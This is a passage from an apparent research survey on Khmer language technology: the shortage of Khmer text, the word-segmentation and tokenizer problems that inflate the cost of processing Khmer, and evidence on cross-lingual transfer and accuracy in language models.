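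Pre-training on 39 million tokens helped very little. Except in headline writing, the model did no better than the smaller model with no pre-training. Increasing the data tenfold raised the summarization score by 14 points, but a second tenfold increase added only 3.4. Translation gains shrank too, though less sharply from Khmer to English. Headline writing, however, gained slightly more from the second increase (5.6 points) than from the first (4.7).

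Some of the improvement in these figures may come from English text rather than Khmer, particularly in translation. If the smaller samples had the same mix as the full set, they contained about 6.5 million and 67 million Khmer tokens, and the amount of English grew along with the Khmer. An experiment that kept the English fixed and varied only the Khmer would separate their effects.

The best summarization score, 26.23, is far below what the articles allow. Choosing the single sentence in each article closest to the reference summary would score 63.51, though no real program could do this because it would need to see the reference first.

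Kaing and colleagues expect more data to help, provided the model grows as well. They use a rule of thumb that training makes the best use of computing power with about 20 tokens of text per parameter. By that rule, their 4.2 billion tokens suit a model of about 210 million parameters, and the Khmer tokens alone would suit one of only 35 million. Developers can go beyond the rule by repeating text, and PrahokBART's training went through its data about 16 times. But large general models train on trillions of tokens, which is more text than is available in Khmer.

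Another tenfold increase in Khmer web text may not be available. PrahokBART's tokens average about 3.5 Khmer characters, and each character takes three bytes, so the 8.7 GB of Khmer in FineWeb2 comes to roughly 0.8 billion tokens, hardly more than PrahokBART was trained on. Less strict filtering, books and private archives could add to that, but the open web probably doesn't have much more unused Khmer text.

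The full PrahokBART beat mBART50 on all four tasks with about a third of the parameters. Small models built for one language have also outperformed large multilingual models in other languages. PrahokBART's advantage depended partly on how its developers prepared the text. Without word segmentation, it scored 18.07 in summarization, below mBART50's 19.67, and the two were almost level in headline writing. The unsegmented version kept a clear lead only in translation, mainly from Khmer to English.

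mBART50 is six years old and far smaller than today's general models. The comparison shows that careful preparation could make up for size in models of that generation, but it isn't evidence that a small Khmer model would beat a large one from 2026.

### Why there is so little Khmer text

Older Khmer fonts such as Limon drew Khmer shapes in place of Latin characters, so a computer stored a Khmer word as a meaningless string of Latin letters and symbols. A search engine cannot match such a string with the same word in Unicode, and a language identifier will not recognise it as Khmer. Text in these fonts is therefore likely to be missing from web collections unless someone has converted it, though the effect on today's collections is not documented. Hong Raksmey's article on NextSpell dates Limon to 1994 and Danh Hong's work on Khmer Unicode to 2001. The older fonts could explain a lack of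 older documents, but they are a weaker explanation for how little Khmer the crawls of the 2010s and 2020s found.

The shortage of paid work on Khmer is better documented. Kaing and colleagues describe research on generating Khmer text as scarce and mostly found in studies that cover many languages. Both the official dictionary and Danh Hong's spellchecker project ran short of money. Volunteers are also few. Khmer Wikipedia has 101 active users, compared with 2,414 on Thai Wikipedia and 4,031 on Vietnamese Wikipedia.

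A small market gives companies little reason to fill the gap. Cambodia has 17.1 million people and a literacy rate of 73.9%, according to Unicode Consortium figures reproduced by Fedora, a free operating system. In 2023 NextSpell charged regular users $12 a year, but far more people used the free version. Icelandic has more text than Khmer despite having far fewer speakers, so the number of potential customers cannot be the whole explanation. Income, schooling, internet access and public funding probably matter more than population, although the figures for these two languages cannot show how much each contributes.

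Other explanations are plausible but still conjecture. Cambodians may publish much of their writing as images, which crawlers save without extracting the words, or may send voice messages instead of typing. They may also write mainly on social networks and in messaging apps, which crawlers cannot access. There appears to be no published estimate of how much Khmer text is missing from collections for these reasons.

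There is firmer evidence that access to text is shrinking in general. Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) point out in *CommonLID* that researchers are no longer allowed to use some once-open collections, including one of Twitter posts, and that such withdrawals are becoming more common. They do not measure the effect on Khmer.

### How weak tools and scarce text reinforce each other

Weak tools limit how much text developers can collect, and the lack of text keeps the tools weak. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues describe this loop in language identification. For many under-served languages, most training text is religious. An identifier trained on scripture may fail to recognise a blog or forum post in the same language, so developers collect few such texts, and the next identifier is also trained mostly on scripture.

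To test identifiers on real web pages, the team asked volunteer speakers to label lines of web text in 109 languages and language varieties. None of the eight identifiers they compared did well on every kind of text. The test still relied on existing identifiers to choose the pages, so it left out any page that all of them had missed.

Religious text dominates many small collections. Penedo and colleagues calculated that in 70% of the 1,868 language-script pairs in FineWeb2, more than half the documents came from websites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. Khmer at least does not rely heavily on Wikipedia, since all of its Wikipedia articles together would make up less than 1% of its FineWeb2 documents.

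For Khmer, the loop between poor tools and poor data comes mainly from word segmentation. Programs marked the word boundaries and parts of speech in Sketch Engine's *kmTenTen*, a web corpus for studying how Khmer words are used. A researcher can use it to find common word combinations, but a new segmenter trained on it would learn the old one's mistakes. Data cleaning also depends on segmentation. FineWeb2 finds near-duplicate documents by comparing runs of five words, so inconsistent word boundaries can make two copies of an article look less alike.

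Poor tools may also reduce the amount of text people write in Khmer. Someone whose phone makes Khmer hard to type, or whose spellchecker marks correct words as errors, has a reason to write in English or send a voice recording instead. No published study appears to have measured this effect.

Fairly simple tools can weaken the loop. Penedo and colleagues listed words that are common in one language and rare in others, then used the lists to remove misidentified documents from badly contaminated collections. In a manual check of three languages, the share of documents in the right language rose by almost 30% in some cases. Khmer needs such lists less because of its script. It would gain more from a segmenter that speakers had corrected on ordinary web pages, including informal ones, since the same tool could improve filtering, the removal of duplicates and the training text.

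## Tokenizers: why the same sentence costs more in Khmer

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and a general language model reads and writes these tokens rather than words or characters. Developers usually build the vocabulary from text that is largely English, so a Khmer sentence takes more tokens than its English translation. Most companies charge by the token, so the Khmer sentence usually costs more to process.

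### Building a vocabulary from bytes

Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. A Khmer character takes three bytes, while a plain Latin letter takes one. A byte-level tokenizer starts with the 256 possible bytes as its vocabulary, so it can represent text in any script. Byte-pair encoding then counts every pair of neighbouring tokens in a large collection of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new token, and counts again. It stops when the vocabulary reaches a size the developers chose in advance, often between 100,000 and 260,000 tokens.

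*Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) works through the phrase *she shakes shoes*. The pair *s* and *h* occurs three times, so it becomes a token first. The next two merges join *sh* to the space before it, and *e* to the *s* after it. Together, the three merges reduce the phrase from 16 tokens to nine.

The English word *Khmer* takes five bytes. The Khmer word for "Khmer", ខ្មែរ, has five code points and takes 15 bytes. In the usual hexadecimal notation, they are

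E1 9E 81 · E1 9F 92 · E1 9E 98 · E1 9F 82 · E1 9E 9A

Every Khmer character begins with the bytes E1 9E or E1 9F, so these two pairs are likely to merge early if the training text contains a fair amount of Khmer. Later merges depend on how often particular characters and words occur.

| Stage | Merges needed so far | Tokens in ខ្មែរ |
|---|---|---|
| Single bytes | 0 | 15 |
| First two bytes of each character joined | 2 | 10 |
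| Every character complete | 7 | 5 |
| Subscript sign joined to the *m* after it | 8 | 4 |
| Whole word | 11 | 1 |

The English word needs only four merges to become a single token, and most of them are useful in other words too. Thousands of English words contain *er*, *mer* occurs in *summer* and *customer*, and *Kh* begins names such as *Khan*. The last merge, which joins *Kh* and *mer*, may never happen because *Khmer* is rare in English text, but the word would still take only two tokens. The Khmer word takes five if its merges stop at complete characters.

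Khmer and English strings compete for the same places in the vocabulary. If one word in a thousand of the training text is Khmer, a word that makes up 1% of Khmer writing is only as frequent in that text as an English word that occurs once in every 100,000 words. Most places therefore go to strings from the languages with the most text.

Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, trained small tokenizers on English and French to test how a language's share of the training text affects its token count. With no French in the training text, French sentences took about 1.8 times as many tokens as English ones. With 25% French, the ratio fell to 1.17. Raising the share from 25% to 75% cut the French token count by only another 2.3% and increased the English count by 3.8%. A modest share can therefore bring most of the benefit. Khmer would probably gain less from the same share, because French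 can reuse many English letter sequences and Khmer can reuse none.

### Cuts that more text cannot repair

Many tokenizers first split text into pieces, then merge only within each piece. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) examined a common splitting pattern, inherited from OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, that treats an unbroken run of letters as one piece. Unicode classes Khmer vowel signs and the subscript sign as marks, not letters, so the pattern cuts ខ្មែរ into five pieces, one for each code point. The word therefore takes at least five tokens, however much Khmer the training text contains.

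In a collection of translated sentences, the letters-only pattern cut Khmer into 5.11 times as many pieces as a pattern that allows marks inside a word. This ratio does not directly measure how many extra tokens Khmer needs, because the pattern that allows marks can leave a whole unspaced Khmer phrase in one piece. To get a better measure, Regmi and colleagues trained pairs of tokenizers on languages that put spaces between words. Nepali, which also writes vowels as marks, took 4.78 tokens per word with the letters-only pattern and 1.58 with the pattern that allows marks. Allowing marks made English text 2.1% longer in tokens, because Nepali strings replaced some English strings in the vocabulary.

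Regmi and colleagues at first blamed a shortage of Nepali text. When they raised its share of the training text from 5% to 95%, the letters-only tokenizer's result changed by only 1.7%, while the corrected tokenizer's result improved by 33.9%. This is unusually clear evidence that the effect of an assumption based on English can look like a lack of data. They found the letters-only pattern in 63.3% of the popular Hugging Face text-generation models they could classify. OpenAI's o200k, the tokenizer of GPT-4o and GPT-5, already allows marks inside words.

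### What the extra tokens cost

The tokenization premium compares the same content in two languages under one tokenizer:

P = tokens in the language / tokens in English

Petrov and colleagues gave the premium its name in 2023 and found values of up to 15, and Ahia and colleagues linked it to the prices users pay in the same year. Take a document of N tokens in English, an answer of M tokens in English, a price of c per token, a writing speed of v tokens per second, and a model that can handle at most W tokens at once (its context window). In the other language,

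price of reading = c × P × N

time to write the answer = P × M / v

usable context = W / P, measured in English tokens.

For Khmer, Serval measured a premium of 3.24 with o200k. The example below uses that figure, an input price of $2.50 per million tokens, and an assumed writing speed of 100 tokens per second. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) gives that price for GPT-4o in May 2026.

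| | English | Khmer |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the document | 10,000 | 32,400 |
| Price of reading it | $0.025 | $0.081 |
| Time to write an answer of 1,000 English tokens | 10 seconds | 32 seconds |
| Complete copies that fit in a window of 128,000 tokens | 12 | 3 |

Khmer text can cost even more than the premium implies when a provider charges a higher rate for long inputs. According to Serval, Google charges $2 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro for inputs of up to 200,000 tokens and $4 for longer ones. A document of 100,000 English tokens costs $0.20. At a premium of 2.43, Serval's Khmer figure for Google's Gemma 3, the Khmer version would have 243,000 tokens and cost $0.97, nearly five times as much.

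The context limit is more noticeable in long conversations because many programs resend the whole history at every turn. With the o200k tokenizer, if each turn adds content that takes 5,000 tokens in English, a 128,000-token window fills at turn 26 in English and at turn 8 in Khmer.

A low premium over English does not guarantee a low bill, because tokenizers also differ in how many tokens they use for the same English text. Serval's English test text took about 84,000 tokens with the tokenizer of Anthropic's current Claude models and 52,000 to 54,000 with the others. Comparing what companies charge to process a whole document avoids this problem.

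### Premiums in the tokenizers of 2026

Serval counted tokens in 1,997 English news sentences and their professional translations.

| Tokenizer | French | Hindi | Khmer | English tokens' worth of Khmer in a 128,000-token window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 1.41 | 1.34 | 2.43 | 52,700 |
| o200k (OpenAI) | 1.36 | 1.61 | 3.24 | 39,500 |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 1.56 | 4.56 | 6.27 | 20,400 |
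| DeepSeek V3 and V4 | 1.55 | 2.90 | 6.46 | 19,800 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 1.58 | 2.63 | 8.50 | 15,100 |
| Tekken (Mistral) | 1.31 | 1.84 | 14.32 | 8,900 |

Tekken has the lowest premium for French and the highest for Khmer. Its Khmer premium is about what we would expect if it had almost no Khmer merges. Regmi and colleagues found that Tekken averages 4.78 bytes of English per token. If a Khmer translation has about as many characters as the English, and each character's three bytes are separate tokens, the premium is 3 × 4.78, or 14.3. Tekken is not one of the letters-only tokenizers, so cuts at vowel signs don't explain its high Khmer premium. Hindi also writes vowels as marks, yet its premium with Tekken is only 1.84. The difference must come largely from how Mistral divided Tekken's vocabulary among languages.

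Khmer text can be split into fewer tokens than this. PrahokBART, which covers only Khmer and English, uses tokens that average about 3.5 Khmer characters. On the same assumption about text length, a Khmer sentence would need roughly 1.4 times as many tokens as its English equivalent does with a typical English tokenizer. But a general tokenizer that covers a hundred languages could not give Khmer as many places in its vocabulary.

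*DEEPSEA* (Han, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 12 South-East Asian languages, compared the tokenizers of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemma 3. All three stayed close to the English token count for languages in Latin script, such as Indonesian and Vietnamese. They used more tokens for Khmer, Lao and Burmese, though the two Google tokenizers used fewer than OpenAI's. The gap between the companies' tokenizers was widest in Lao, where GPT-5's premium approached 7.0 and Gemini 3 Pro's was 2.3. Lao is in a higher resource class than Khmer, but its premium with OpenAI's tokenizer is about twice Khmer's, so a language's overall resource level is a poor guide to its premium.

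Script alone does not determine the premium either. Roy and colleagues translated 120 short programming lessons and found a GPT-4o premium of 2.37 for Yoruba, which uses Latin letters with added marks, and 1.56 for Bengali, which has its own script. They checked the Bengali translations more thoroughly than the Yoruba ones.

Newer tokenizers have generally narrowed the gap, but unevenly. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) used the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to compare 31 languages, not including Khmer. Between OpenAI's 2023 and 2024 tokenizers, the premium fell from 5.41 to 1.53 for Hindi, but only from 9.99 to 6.76 for Amharic, which uses the Ethiopic script. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) found a larger improvement between Meta's Llama 3.1 and Llama 4. The average premium for Amharic and Tigrinya, which uses the same script, fell from 9.26 to 3.24. Meta trained Llama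 4 on ten times as much multilingual text as Llama 3.1 and gave it a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, up from 128,000. A larger vocabulary helps only the scripts that receive some of the new tokens, and Llama 4's premium for N'Ko, a West African script, was still close to 9.

Premiums from different studies are hard to compare. For Vietnamese with o200k, Câmara reports 3.56, while Churchill and Skiena, using different sentences, report 1.50. The way the text is stored may explain some of the gap, because a tokenizer can split a word it would otherwise keep whole if the accents are stored as separate characters. Somide divides tokens per word in one language by tokens per word in English, which equals the premium as defined here only if both versions have the same number of words. Zulu fits more into each word than English does, and its figure with o200k is 2.26 by Somide's method and 1.62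 in Câmara's direct count.

### Adding tokens to a finished model

The most reliable remedy is to give Khmer more places before training a model. Replacing the vocabulary later is difficult because each token has an embedding, a list of numbers through which the model receives it, and the model has learned to work with the existing ones. Churchill and Skiena looked for a way to add tokens without further training. They gave a new token to each character that the original tokenizer splits into several parts. If those parts have embeddings e₁, …, e_k, the simplest method gives the new token their average:

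e_new = (e₁ + … + e_k) / k

Of the methods tried, simple averaging worked best overall. The more elaborate ones passed the parts through some of the model's layers and then searched for a single embedding that would produce a similar result.

The test used Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, and sentences in 12 languages, not including Khmer. Churchill and Skiena ran each sentence with the old tokens and with the new ones, averaged the model's final internal values for each version, and measured how closely the two averages pointed in the same direction, with 1 meaning exactly the same. The average score was 0.81. Chinese scored 0.98, Bengali 0.72 and Amharic 0.62.

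These figures do not show whether the model still answers correctly. Churchill and Skiena point out that even 0.999 means little by itself, since a model might produce similar values for every sentence. Averaging could also make Khmer characters harder to tell apart. The first and third characters of ខ្មែរ share two of their three bytes, so if the tokenizer splits them into single bytes, two-thirds of each average is identical.

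New tokens can also cause errors when the model writes. It may split a character's probability between the new token and the first of the old tokens that made up the character, and then choose something else. One solution is to use the new tokens only for input, but a Khmer answer would then take as long to write as before.

Even if it worked perfectly, the method would leave a considerable premium because it adds single characters rather than whole words. Tekken's Khmer premium would fall from 14.32 to about 4.8, still well above o200k's 3.24. Longer tokens could save more, but when Serval added 24,269 French tokens to Qwen3's tokenizer, the French premium fell only from 1.56 to 1.43. Serval did not test how this would affect a model's answers.

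### Whether a high premium lowers accuracy

It is unclear whether a model understands a language less well when the tokenizer breaks it into more pieces. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (da Silva and Eicher, 2026), a controlled study of reading comprehension, found no conclusive link between the number of tokens a language needs and how far models fell below their English scores. The study counted tokens with OpenAI's 2023 tokenizer rather than each model's own, and it did not test Khmer.

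Somide compared premiums with GPT-4o's accuracy in 15 African languages and found a correlation of 0.039, which is practically zero. Wolof had a premium of 1.52 and an accuracy of 37%, while Amharic had a premium of 7.36 and an accuracy of 59%. The test is weaker than it looks, because all the premiums except Amharic's lie between 1.35 and 2.26, and Somide calculated them per word. However, Serval cites a study by Lundin and colleagues that found lower accuracy in African languages that need more tokens per word.

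Comparing languages cannot settle the question, because a language with many tokens per word often has little training text as well. Regmi and colleagues therefore trained the same small model with each of their two Nepali tokenizers. With equal computing power, the model with the corrected tokenizer predicted unseen Nepali text 4.43% better, measured in bits per byte. This was partly because each token covered more text, so the model trained on more text overall. When the other model was trained on the same text, using 59% more computing power, the corrected one was still 0.65% better. That remaining difference comes from a single training run and could be chance, and predicting text well does not guarantee answering questions correctly.

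Khmer text therefore certainly costs more to process, but a direct effect on accuracy is unproven and should not be inferred from the higher cost. The clear exception is a document too long for the model's context window. With Tekken, a document that takes 10,000 tokens in English takes about 143,000 in Khmer, which exceeds a window of 128,000. The software must then drop or shorten part of the document, and the model cannot answer questions about text it never received. Tests with short passages would not detect this loss.

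## What models carry over from English and what they do not

Web collections contain thousands of English documents for every Khmer one, so a chatbot that answers well in Khmer must rely mostly on what it learned from other languages (cross-lingual transfer).

### How transfer works

A language model passes text through a series of layers, each of which recalculates the numbers that represent the text. Researchers have examined these numbers and formed a rough account of how a model handles several languages. In this account, the early layers convert a question into a representation of its meaning, the middle layers work on that representation, and the late layers turn the result into words in a particular language.

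A model's representations of different languages overlap most in its middle layers. Brinkmann and colleagues found in 2025 that models represent grammatical concepts similarly across languages with very different structures. This finding partly motivated *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026). Information about which language the model is using appears in the later layers, according to research cited in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026).

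The representation that a model shares across languages often resembles English. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) reviews experiments in which models processed other languages through English-like representations, or briefly represented words in Latin letters before writing them in another script. Japanese models, however, switched between English and Japanese depending on the target language. The shared representation therefore seems to depend on a model's training text, which English usually dominates.

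Transfer depends on more than similar representations. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) points out that it also depends on the format of the task, shared vocabulary and how much text in the target language the model was trained on.

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments to measure how much languages help each other. They treat text in other languages as a discounted addition to a language's own text:

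effective text = own text + τ₁ × (text in language 1) + τ₂ × (text in language 2) + …

Each weight τ measures how much a token in another language helps the model with the target language. Text counts for less each time it is repeated, and a text of U tokens never counts as more than U × (1 + 1/λ) tokens, however often the model trains on it. The constant λ is estimated from the experiments.

English text matters for Khmer even if each English token has a very small weight, because Khmer has only roughly 0.8 billion tokens of web text. Assuming an English token is worth a hundredth of a Khmer token, a trillion English tokens would add the equivalent of 10 billion Khmer tokens. But the formula predicts only overall performance, and a model still needs Khmer text to learn how to spell Khmer words.

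Longpre and colleagues compared models trained on an equal mix of two languages with models trained on one, to find out which languages help each other most. A pair's score is zero if the mixed model needed as much text in the target language as the single-language model, positive if it needed less, and negative if it needed more. Pairs that share a script averaged −0.23, while pairs with different scripts averaged −0.39. Sharing a language family also helped, but less than sharing a script. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages.

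Khmer has few of these advantages. Vietnamese, its only relative with plentiful text, uses Latin letters. Thai has many of the same Pali and Sanskrit loanwords but writes them in its own script. *Echoes Across Vietnam's Highlands, Delta, and Coast* presents its Khmer, Cham and Tay-Nung articles partly as a way to separate the effects of shared words, shared script and shared meaning. In its tests, models that predicted text well, or found documents by shared words, could still fail to generalize meaning from one document to another. Good text prediction in Khmer is therefore weak evidence that knowledge has transferred.

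Shared vocabulary can also mislead a model. Han and colleagues found that the word *lawas* caused some wrong answers to mathematics problems in Ilocano, a language of the Philippines. The word means "week" in the Ilocano problems but "body" in the related language Cebuano, and some models began reasoning about health instead of time. Khmer's separate script should prevent most errors of this kind, but it also limits what models can carry over to Khmer from other languages.

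### Competition for space in one model

A model has a fixed number of parameters, and every language it learns uses some of them. Researchers call the resulting loss the curse of multilinguality. Longpre and colleagues describe a model's error in predicting text in one language as

L = L∞ + A × K^φ / N^α + B × K^ψ / D^β,

where K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the amount of text in each language. L∞ is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. They found φ = 0.11, so adding languages increases the part of the error that comes from the model's limited size. The value of ψ was −0.04, so adding languages slightly reduces the part that comes from limited text, which is a sign of transfer.

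By this formula, a model can cover four times as many languages without getting worse at any of them if it has 1.4 times as many parameters and is trained on 2.74 times as much text in total. Each language needs 32% less text than before, because the model learns some of what it needs from the others. Training takes about 3.8 times as much computation.

These figures apply only if every language gets an equal share of the training text, but Khmer gets a tiny one in practice. They also come from models with at most 8 billion parameters. The penalty shrinks as models grow, so competition for space is probably a smaller problem in frontier models than in small ones. That would fit Han and colleagues' finding that small models lose far more of their English performance in low-resource languages than large models do, although the small models may also have been trained on less text in these languages.

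For a language with as little text as Khmer, sharing a model with other languages probably helps more than it hurts. Longpre and colleagues trained models for eight languages, both from scratch and from a model already trained on hundreds of languages. Starting from the multilingual model gave better results until training reached 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Khmer's web text is less than 1% of the lower figure.

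### Barrier or noise

When a model answers a question in one language but fails on its translation, the knowledge may be tied to the language the model learned it in. Developers could then remove this barrier only by changing how they train the model. Alternatively, the model may have access to the knowledge in both languages but be less certain in one, so its answers vary more. Asking the same question several times should reduce this noise.

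*Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (Piratla, Jain and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a question drawn from a Hindi document: when was the organisation Kreeda Bharti established? Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answers 1992 in Hindi but is often wrong in Hebrew. The researchers found that the Hebrew answers scattered around 1992, as they would if the problem were noise. A barrier would instead have produced guesses from any period of history.

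Their account gives each possible answer i a score zᵢ. The chance that the model gives that answer is

P(i) = exp(α × zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(α × zⱼ),

where a higher α means greater confidence. With noise, the scores are the same in both languages but α is lower in one. Suppose three possible answers have scores of 2, 1 and 0. With α at 2, the model gives the top answer 87% of the time. With α at 0.5, it does so only 51% of the time, but the top answer is still the most common one, so a vote over many attempts would select it in both languages. With a barrier, the scores themselves differ and another answer comes out on top. Voting would then make the two languages disagree more consistently.

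Piratla and colleagues collected ten answers per question from five models on two tests. ECLeKTic has questions based on Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of 12 languages, along with translations into the others. The second test has multiple-choice exam questions with the languages of the question and options mixed. The differences between languages shrank as they combined more answers. With all ten combined, answers agreed across languages in about 90% of ECLeKTic cases and 95% of exam cases. Where a model answered consistently in the original language, the gap between languages almost disappeared.

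Making a model less random does not have the same effect as voting. Gemini always answered 1986 to the Kreeda Bharti question when its randomness setting was zero, while its ordinary answers averaged 1991.7.

Piratla and colleagues also tried to reduce noise within a single prompt by adding five translations of the question in scripts other than the original's. The table gives the percentage of cases where a model was right in both the original language and the other one.

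| Model | Question alone | Translated into English first | With five translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.2 | 41.9 | 45.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.3 | 54.7 | 55.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 29.0 | 27.9 | 32.5 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 50.1 | 54.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.7 | 36.2 | 35.7 |

The extra translations helped every model, but translating into English first slightly lowered the scores of both GPT-5 models. The translations came with the dataset, so an ordinary user would not have them.

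The evidence for noise is strong for the languages in these tests, but the 90% and 95% figures measure agreement, not correctness. If a model gives the same wrong answer in two languages, that counts as agreement. Piratla and colleagues limit their conclusion to languages that are well represented in the training data. Khmer is probably not one of them, so a model could face real barriers in Khmer that it does not face in Hindi or Hebrew. Repeating the test with Khmer questions would show whether voting helps there too.

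### Crossing from one script to another

Even in well-represented languages, some translations of a question are harder than others. In *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) studied five models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They used questions from ECLeKTic and from MultiLoKo, which covers local knowledge in 31 languages.

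The researchers estimated that accuracy was 12 to 13 percentage points lower when the model answered in a language with a different script from the question's original language, after allowing for the model, the original language and the model's reading comprehension in the language of the answer. Whether the two languages belonged to the same family made no significant difference. On this estimate, a model that reads French and Hindi equally well would answer a question originally written in Italian less accurately in Hindi than in French, because Hindi uses a different script from Italian. Without these adjustments, the gap in ECLeKTic was smaller, at 6 to 7 points for each of the three models whose scores the researchers break down by script.

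Names appear to cause part of the problem. When a name is written in another script, it is spelled by sound, often in several plausible ways, and the model may not connect the new spelling with the one it learned. Bandarkar and colleagues tested this by starting the model's reasoning with the key name in its original language. Accuracy rose by 2.1 points on questions that crossed scripts and by 0.5 points on the rest, which closed about a quarter of the gap.

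Piratla and colleagues found a much larger effect with Gemini 2.0 models. Putting the original names in the translated questions recovered 60% to 70% of the accuracy lost when questions were translated. They changed the questions and measured the loss over all languages, so the two results are not directly comparable. Unfamiliar names do not always prevent transfer. Models correctly answered a question about Pavagadh, a Hindu pilgrimage site, in almost every language, although the name appears on the web only in Hindi, English and Korean.

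Some of the script gap may come from the test questions. Bandarkar and colleagues acknowledge that translators may make more mistakes or arbitrary choices when they write a rare name in a new script. A person reading the translation might not recognise the name either.

Training can reduce the problem a little. Bandarkar and colleagues trained two models on a few hundred examples of reasoning about what a name might have been before translation. The smaller model's ECLeKTic accuracy rose from 15.1% to 16.3% in non-Latin-script languages and from 20.1% to 20.8% in Latin-script ones. Since the examples contained no answers to the test questions, the model must already have known some of the answers it had been getting wrong.

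Noise could explain a gap between scripts, because an unfamiliar spelling might make a model less certain without cutting it off from what it knows. Asking each question several times, taking the most common answer, and comparing the results for questions that cross scripts with those for questions that do not would help test this. Either way, Khmer is at a disadvantage, because almost everything a model learns from another language has to cross into the Khmer script. Khmer users may avoid some of these failures because English names are often left in Latin letters.

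### Understanding a translated passage

The tests so far required models to recall facts. Da Silva and Eicher mostly removed that requirement by giving models the text that contained the answer. They asked five 2026 models questions about 150 articles from a website of the Jehovah's Witnesses, who translate them into many languages. The questions, correct answers and responses were always in English, and only the language of the article changed.

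The main score, from 0 to 1, measures how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one. It was 0.456 when the article was in English and averaged 0.078 lower in 16 other languages, a drop of 17%. The researchers tested Portuguese separately, as an example of a well-resourced language other than English.

| Language of the article | Loss compared with English | Loss compared with Portuguese |
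|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 0.061 | 0 |
| Average of 16 languages, each weighted equally | 0.077 | 0.016 |
| Swahili | 0.045 | −0.016 |
| Average of five class 1 languages | 0.085 | 0.024 |
| Fon (Benin) | 0.104 | 0.043 |
| Aymara (Andes) | 0.109 | 0.048 |
| Ayacucho Quechua (Peru) | 0.120 | 0.059 |

About four-fifths of the average loss already appears in Portuguese, so most of the measured gap is between English and other languages in general, and only a small part is between well-resourced languages and under-served ones. Khmer was not tested. The average loss for class 1, Khmer's class, is 19%, but languages in that class differ too much for this to be a reliable estimate for Khmer.

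The English advantage may come partly from wording. A model that reads the English article can repeat the phrases that appear in the correct answer, while a model that reads the Portuguese one has to translate and may choose different words. The gap was 0.242 for questions whose answer appears directly in the text and 0.044 for questions about the article's overall purpose, as we would expect if copying played a part. But some of the loss is real. When people compared two answers by the same model to the same question, they preferred the one based on the better-resourced language in 61.6% of 138 clear judgments.

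In another respect, the 17% figure probably understates the loss. In a small check with 36 questions, four models scored 0.285 without seeing any article. The English article added 0.147 to that score, the Portuguese one 0.087, and those in class 1 languages 0.053 on average. The gain was therefore 41% smaller with the Portuguese article than with the English one, and 64% smaller with the class 1 articles. The subject matter may also favour under-served languages, because so much of their training text is religious writing.

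Da Silva and Eicher found no correlation between the size of the gap and the use of a non-Latin script. This is consistent with the script gap in recall, because a model given the article can find a name there and has less need to match it with something it learned in another script. But the panel had only three languages with non-Latin scripts, Georgian, Nepali and Amharic, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

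### Working through English

If models understand Khmer but work better in English, telling them to do part of the task in English should help. Han and colleagues gave models mathematics and science questions in 12 South-East Asian languages, using two versions of the test with the same questions. In one, the instructions were in English and told the model to reason in English. In the other, both the instructions and the reasoning were in the language of the question.

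In every comparison, models did as well or better when they reasoned in English. The advantage was larger in low-resource languages, and larger in science than in school mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Pro did almost equally well in mathematics whether or not it reasoned in English, while smaller open models gained more from English, especially in science. The instructions changed language along with the reasoning, so the results do not show how much each contributed.

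Han and colleagues also asked models to summarize English articles in one sentence in each language. The models either wrote the summary directly in the target language or wrote it in English first and then translated it. For SEA-LION v4, an open model adapted to the region, writing in English first raised the score by 4.4 points on ChrF's 100-point scale in low-resource languages and by 1.0 in high-resource ones. The model evidently identified an article's main point less well when it had to write directly in a low-resource language. Since the articles were in English, the gain does not show that the model could read a Khmer article equally well. The published averages also combine Khmer with seven other low-resource languages.

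The benefit of translating into English first depends on the model. In *Left Behind*, Beibitkhan (2026) had models translate questions from Kazakh and Mongolian into English, answer them and translate the answers back. Two Chinese models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek V3.2, gained an average of 2.2 points in Kazakh and 4.3 in Mongolian, while five models trained mainly on English lost about a point. Beibitkhan suggests that these five already work through English internally, so an explicit translation adds nothing. That would fit the evidence on how models work internally, but the test had only 50 questions and another language model graded the answers, so differences of a few points could be chance.

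Working through English also cannot recover a detail that the model misread in the original question. For Khmer, a more informative test would compare a model's answers to the original questions with its answers to professional English translations. If the professional translations helped much more than the model's own, the main weakness would be in reading Khmer.

### A favourable case that still falls short

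Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *Why Low-Resource NLP Needs More Than Cross-Lingual Transfer* that large commercial models are noticeably less fluent in Luxembourgish than in neighbouring languages and often confuse it with German. Yet Luxembourgish has almost everything that should make transfer easy. It uses Latin letters, is closely related to German and has borrowed many words from French. It is also a national language with a standard spelling, good dictionaries and an unusually large amount of online text for its roughly 400,000 speakers.

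Part of the reason is poor data. Philippy and colleagues checked collections of English sentences paired with Luxembourgish translations, which can help a model connect the two languages. In one collection, less than 1% of the supposed Luxembourgish sentences were in another language, but in three others the figures were 21%, 70% and 99%. The team made better pairs from a local news site, but only by using what they knew about the site. For example, they only tried to match articles published within three days of each other.

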